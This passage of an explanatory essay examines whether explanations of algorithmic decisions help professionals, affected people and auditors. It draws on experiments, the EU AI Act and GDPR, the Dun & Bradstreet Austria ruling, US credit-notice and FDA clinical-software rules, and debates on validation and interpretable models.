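The two kinds of help look equally good, but the comparison is weak. The data for people who got no help, and for those who got only information about the setting, came from the earlier experiments. People weren't randomly assigned to either these groups or the one that saw explanations, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The task also suited both kinds of help unusually well. The computer failed only in certain weather, and one of the screens showed the weather. When the advice was wrong, the explanation cited charts that contradicted it or were ambiguous, so a careful reader could notice the mistake. Real attributions seldom reveal mistakes this way. More generally, information about the setting helps when it gives people some idea of where the advice goes wrong, as when the shop manager learned that her forecasting software ignored local events.

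### Teaching people where the model fails

A hospital that knows its model does badly on transplant patients can tell the doctors. Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried this approach with 225 participants who judged hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Descriptions of how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of case could improve decisions by helping people spot its failures and by making them rely on it more where it did well.

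In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used software to find groups of cases where people trust an AI too much or too little, and to describe each group in a written rule. People then practised on examples, got feedback, and read the rule. When the task was to find traffic lights in blurry street photographs, this training raised accuracy by about 5%. But people who got the software's advice on when to trust the AI, without the practice, did worse. Training brought no clear benefit when people answered questions with a chatbot's help, possibly because the chatbot's own explanations already influenced how much they trusted it.

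These participants were lay people learning a simple task. There is less evidence about professionals, and it is less encouraging. The doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. But that course covered AI in general, and a doctor can know that language models make mistakes without knowing which suggestions are wrong. A short lesson on the particular model's faults might work better, but a hospital can teach only the faults it has found, and it would have to repeat the lesson whenever an update changed them.

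## Should the law require explanations?

Some laws already require companies to explain their algorithms, and some reward them for doing so. The experiments with decision-makers are evidence against laws that rely on explanations to help professionals catch a model's mistakes. But the experiments have little bearing on whether a bank should tell applicants why it rejected them, or whether auditors should use explanations to look for a model's faults.

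### Who is the explanation for?

Suppose a bank's algorithm recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's record shows an unpaid debt, which she in fact paid off years ago. If the loan officer sees this explanation, he will probably follow the recommendation, because an unpaid debt is a good reason to refuse. The applicant knows she paid, so she could use the same explanation to get her record corrected. An auditor who read thousands of explanations might discover that the bank's software often misses repayments.

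An experiment on loan officers would not measure how explanations benefit applicants. Suppose a bank turns down 10,000 people a year, 200 of them because of errors in their records. If it gives no reasons, perhaps 5% of those 200 successfully challenge the decision, and the bank corrects 10 mistakes. If it tells people the reason, such as an unpaid debt on their record, perhaps 40% succeed, and it corrects 80. The officers could be equally accurate in both cases, because the corrections come after they decide.

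In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) similarly distinguish between helping individuals contest decisions and letting the public hold organisations to account. They call transparency meaningful only if people can act on what they learn. Telling the applicant about the debt does her little good if nobody at the bank will look at her receipt.

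European and American laws serve different purposes:

| Law | Who informs whom | Main purpose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer informs the organisation using the system | Better decisions | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system informs the person affected | Contesting the decision | August 2026, but perhaps with no effect until December 2027 |
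| EU data protection law (the GDPR), Article 15 | Organisation that makes the automated decision informs the person affected | Contesting the decision | May 2018 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender informs the applicant | Correcting mistakes and preventing discrimination | 1970s |
| US exemption for clinical decision support | Software maker informs the clinician | Better decisions | December 2016 |

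### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require a feature attribution for every patient. A hospital could use the rest of the information to tell doctors how often an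 alert is right, or to warn them about transplant patients. The experiments support such warnings better than they support attributions.

Under Article 14, in the European Commission's text, the developer must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the article's aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Awareness alone may not achieve this, since wrong suggestions still misled the doctors who had taken a course on AI. A hospital could instead give its staff some cases where the advice is known to be wrong and measure how often they reject it.

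Article 86, also in the European Commission's text, applies when an organisation uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly harms someone. That person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This covers decisions a person made with an algorithm's help. The article doesn't cover most medical software, because Annex III lists few medical uses. A patient whose doctor followed a sepsis alert would usually have no right to an explanation under this article.

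The right also applies only where no other EU law provides it. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this may limit its practical effect, because the GDPR contains a similar right.

### When do these duties begin?

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

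Even then, the duties will not cover every system in use. A system already on the market when they begin will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to products if another EU law protects people equally well.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally began on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

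### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in court papers, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. A court ruled that she was entitled to a better explanation, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already said enough.

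CK went back to court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert said she needed, among other things, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Comparing her score with the others would let her check whether the explanation was true.

The Austrian court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They said the right's main purpose was to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. A complex formula would not be enough because most people couldn't understand it. The Austrian court could accept as enough a counterfactual explanation, which would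 tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

A company can't refuse to give an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

This GDPR right might still apply when a call screener or loan officer follows every algorithmic score. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", which seems to exclude decision support, but the Court had already read these words broadly in 2023, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. A credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

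Allowing counterfactuals makes sense if the purpose is to contest the decision, but a company may have several true ones to choose from. Suppose CK would have been accepted if she had been ten years older, lived in another district, or had two more years of credit history. The company might prefer to mention her credit history, which sounds reasonable, although the district would give her a better reason to object. She can't tell what the company has left out, so a court or authority needs to be able to check.

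In the loan experiment by Chae and colleagues, counterfactuals helped people make slightly better decisions about other people's applications. The experiment doesn't show whether counterfactuals would have helped the applicants themselves. To find out, researchers could give some rejected applicants reasons and others none, then compare how many mistakes each group got corrected.

### Reasons for refusing credit

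Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't just say that her score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, warned lenders that this requirement applies even if they use a model too complex to explain.

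When Congress required lenders in 1976 to give reasons for denying credit, a Senate report argued that this would discourage discrimination, teach people how lenders judged them, and let them correct mistakes. None of these benefits depends on the loan officer making better decisions.

The notices can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B advises against giving more than four reasons and says that a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time.

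The commentary also allows two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points with those of people who only just passed, or with those of all applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant needs 80 points and gets 60:

| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
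| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 31 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 80 | 100 |

She loses the most points on her debts (11) when compared with people who just passed, but on her payment history (20) when compared with all applicants. Both answers are correct, so a refusal has no single main reason even when the score is a simple sum of points. The first comparison is more useful if she wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan.

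### The American exemption for clinical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, treats some decision-support software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted software for clinicians that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with patient-specific or general medical information and support a professional's decisions about care. The maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

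In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to build it and how well it did in tests. It also recommends that they point out missing or unusual patient data. The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. To be exempt, software must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, because the statute requires it. Urgent alerts are harder to exempt because a clinician may have no time for that review. The 2022 guidance listed sepsis alarm software among the devices the FDA regulates.

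This law exempts software from the regulator's checks partly because clinicians can check it themselves, so the evidence from decision-makers matters most here. A busy clinician may not review a recommendation, or may not notice what is wrong with it. Clinicians followed biased advice about X-rays even when heatmaps exposed the bias. Software that reads X-rays can't qualify for the exemption, but the nurses and doctors in Choudhury and colleagues' study also accepted half of an AI's wrong recommendations about written cases. Neither experiment gave clinicians all the information the FDA recommends, and the full set might work better. Until someone shows that it does, the opportunity to review is a poor substitute for independent testing.

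### Is validation enough?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who study AI in medicine, argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that hospitals should not rely on explanations of individual outputs. A clinician who sees a bright region on a heatmap may assume that the model found what she would have looked for there. The three researchers prefer thorough validation, which tests how well the model works, including on patients from other hospitals. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model's behaviour across many cases.

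Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related argument in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Doctors had good reason to use these drugs because patients got better. London also warns that a plausible theory of how a treatment works can be wrong.

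Advice can be dangerous even when the explanation for it is convincing. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that the patient is at higher risk of dying, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed them. A doctor who had asked for an explanation would probably have found that one convincing. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its results in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular beats.

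The comparison with drugs has limits. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, but a model's predictions depend on how each hospital records its data. The Epic sepsis model did much worse at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, while many tests of models measure only how well the models predict outcomes in old records.

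Ghassemi and her colleagues could fairly reply that independent validation exposed the Epic model's errors. Attributions on individual alerts would not have shown how often it was wrong. The example supports a legal duty to validate if that duty includes independent tests where hospitals use the model and new tests when patients or records change.

But validation can't replace the explanation owed to a loan applicant. Even if she knows that the model was right for 95% of applicants in a test, she can't tell from that whether she is among the other 5%, or whether the bank has the wrong figure for her debts.

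### Should the law prefer simple models?

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. She argues that if a separate explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which.

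Rudin also denies that complex models are generally more accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or number of convictions. Her example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for three groups:

1. men aged 18 to 20
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
3. anyone with more than three previous offences

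On data from Florida, a set of rules that predicts arrest for some people and no arrest for everyone else was about as accurate as the commercial program COMPAS. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model does equally well. A weaker version would only require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

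Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, reply that a model is interpretable only to someone who can understand it. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions, is easy to follow when small but can become overwhelming when large. Even when the tree is readable, people tend to assume, not always correctly, that its first question uses the most important fact.

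They also point out that some separate explanations are true. A program can change one input, run the model again and report what happened, as the GDPR ruling allows. The report is correct for that one case, even though it doesn't reproduce the whole model. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger against a simplified copy of a model than against such a counterfactual, although the counterfactual leaves out most of how the model works.

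Interpretable models also don't reliably help the decision-maker. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the formula helped the researchers find its worst mistake but didn't help participants correct it. A defendant scored by Rudin's rules could check his age and record against them and object that they treat men aged 18 to 20 differently from women of the same age. Her proposal is therefore more useful to defendants and auditors than to judges.

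### Using explanations to find faults

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained many models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. The X-rays of people with COVID-19 often came from different hospitals than the X-rays of people without it, so a model could tell the two groups apart by recognising where an image came from. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee investigated this problem in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. On X-rays from the collections used in training, their models gave a randomly chosen patient with COVID-19 a higher score than one without it more than 99% of the time. On X-rays from other hospitals, the figure fell to about 70%.

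Heatmaps helped the researchers find out why. The heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The researchers also trained another network to alter X-rays so that a healthy one would look like a COVID-19 case to the model, or the reverse. This network changed the markers and the borders as well as the lungs.

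The researchers found that something was wrong by testing the models on other hospitals' X-rays, and the explanations suggested what it was. Unlike a clinician using a heatmap, the researchers could compare many images, already had reason to suspect the models, and could alter an X-ray to test an idea.

Explanations can also miss faults. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced what an image model had learned with random numbers. Some heatmap methods produced nearly the same pictures afterwards, so those pictures couldn't have shown much about what the model had learned. In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a mark on the image or a blurred background. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing a signal that the user didn't already know to look for, especially a subtle one like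 blur. Some feature attributions also suggested that sound models relied on such signals.

An auditor should therefore run more tests when an explanation looks suspicious, but should not take an innocent-looking one as proof that the model is sound. This makes access to the system more useful than a file of finished explanations. The Digital Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide both for the systems it supervises.

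### What is owed to the person affected?

Consumer groups defend explanations mainly as a way to challenge decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that people can't challenge an unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decision without knowing the reason for it. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

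The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives this a broader basis in *The Right to Explanation* (*Journal of Political Philosophy*, 2022). She argues that people have an interest in being able to speak up for themselves, which requires knowing the rules that others apply to them. They need to know these rules to get mistakes corrected and to plan. For example, someone who knows that a bank counts existing debts can pay them down before she applies for a loan.

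A list of factors and a second review by a competent person help the applicant more together than either does alone. One could object that the review would help her more than the list, because she needs the right decision. But a reviewer who sees the same faulty record will probably repeat the mistake unless the applicant knows which entry to dispute.

Another objection is that people who know the rules can exploit them, as when customers switch to Oxford shoes because a lender favors people who wear them. For this reason, a lender can fairly keep some details of a fraud check secret. But paying down debts makes a borrower safer, so a lender loses nothing by telling people that debts count. If it fears that customers will learn that shoes count too, it has a reason to stop considering shoes.
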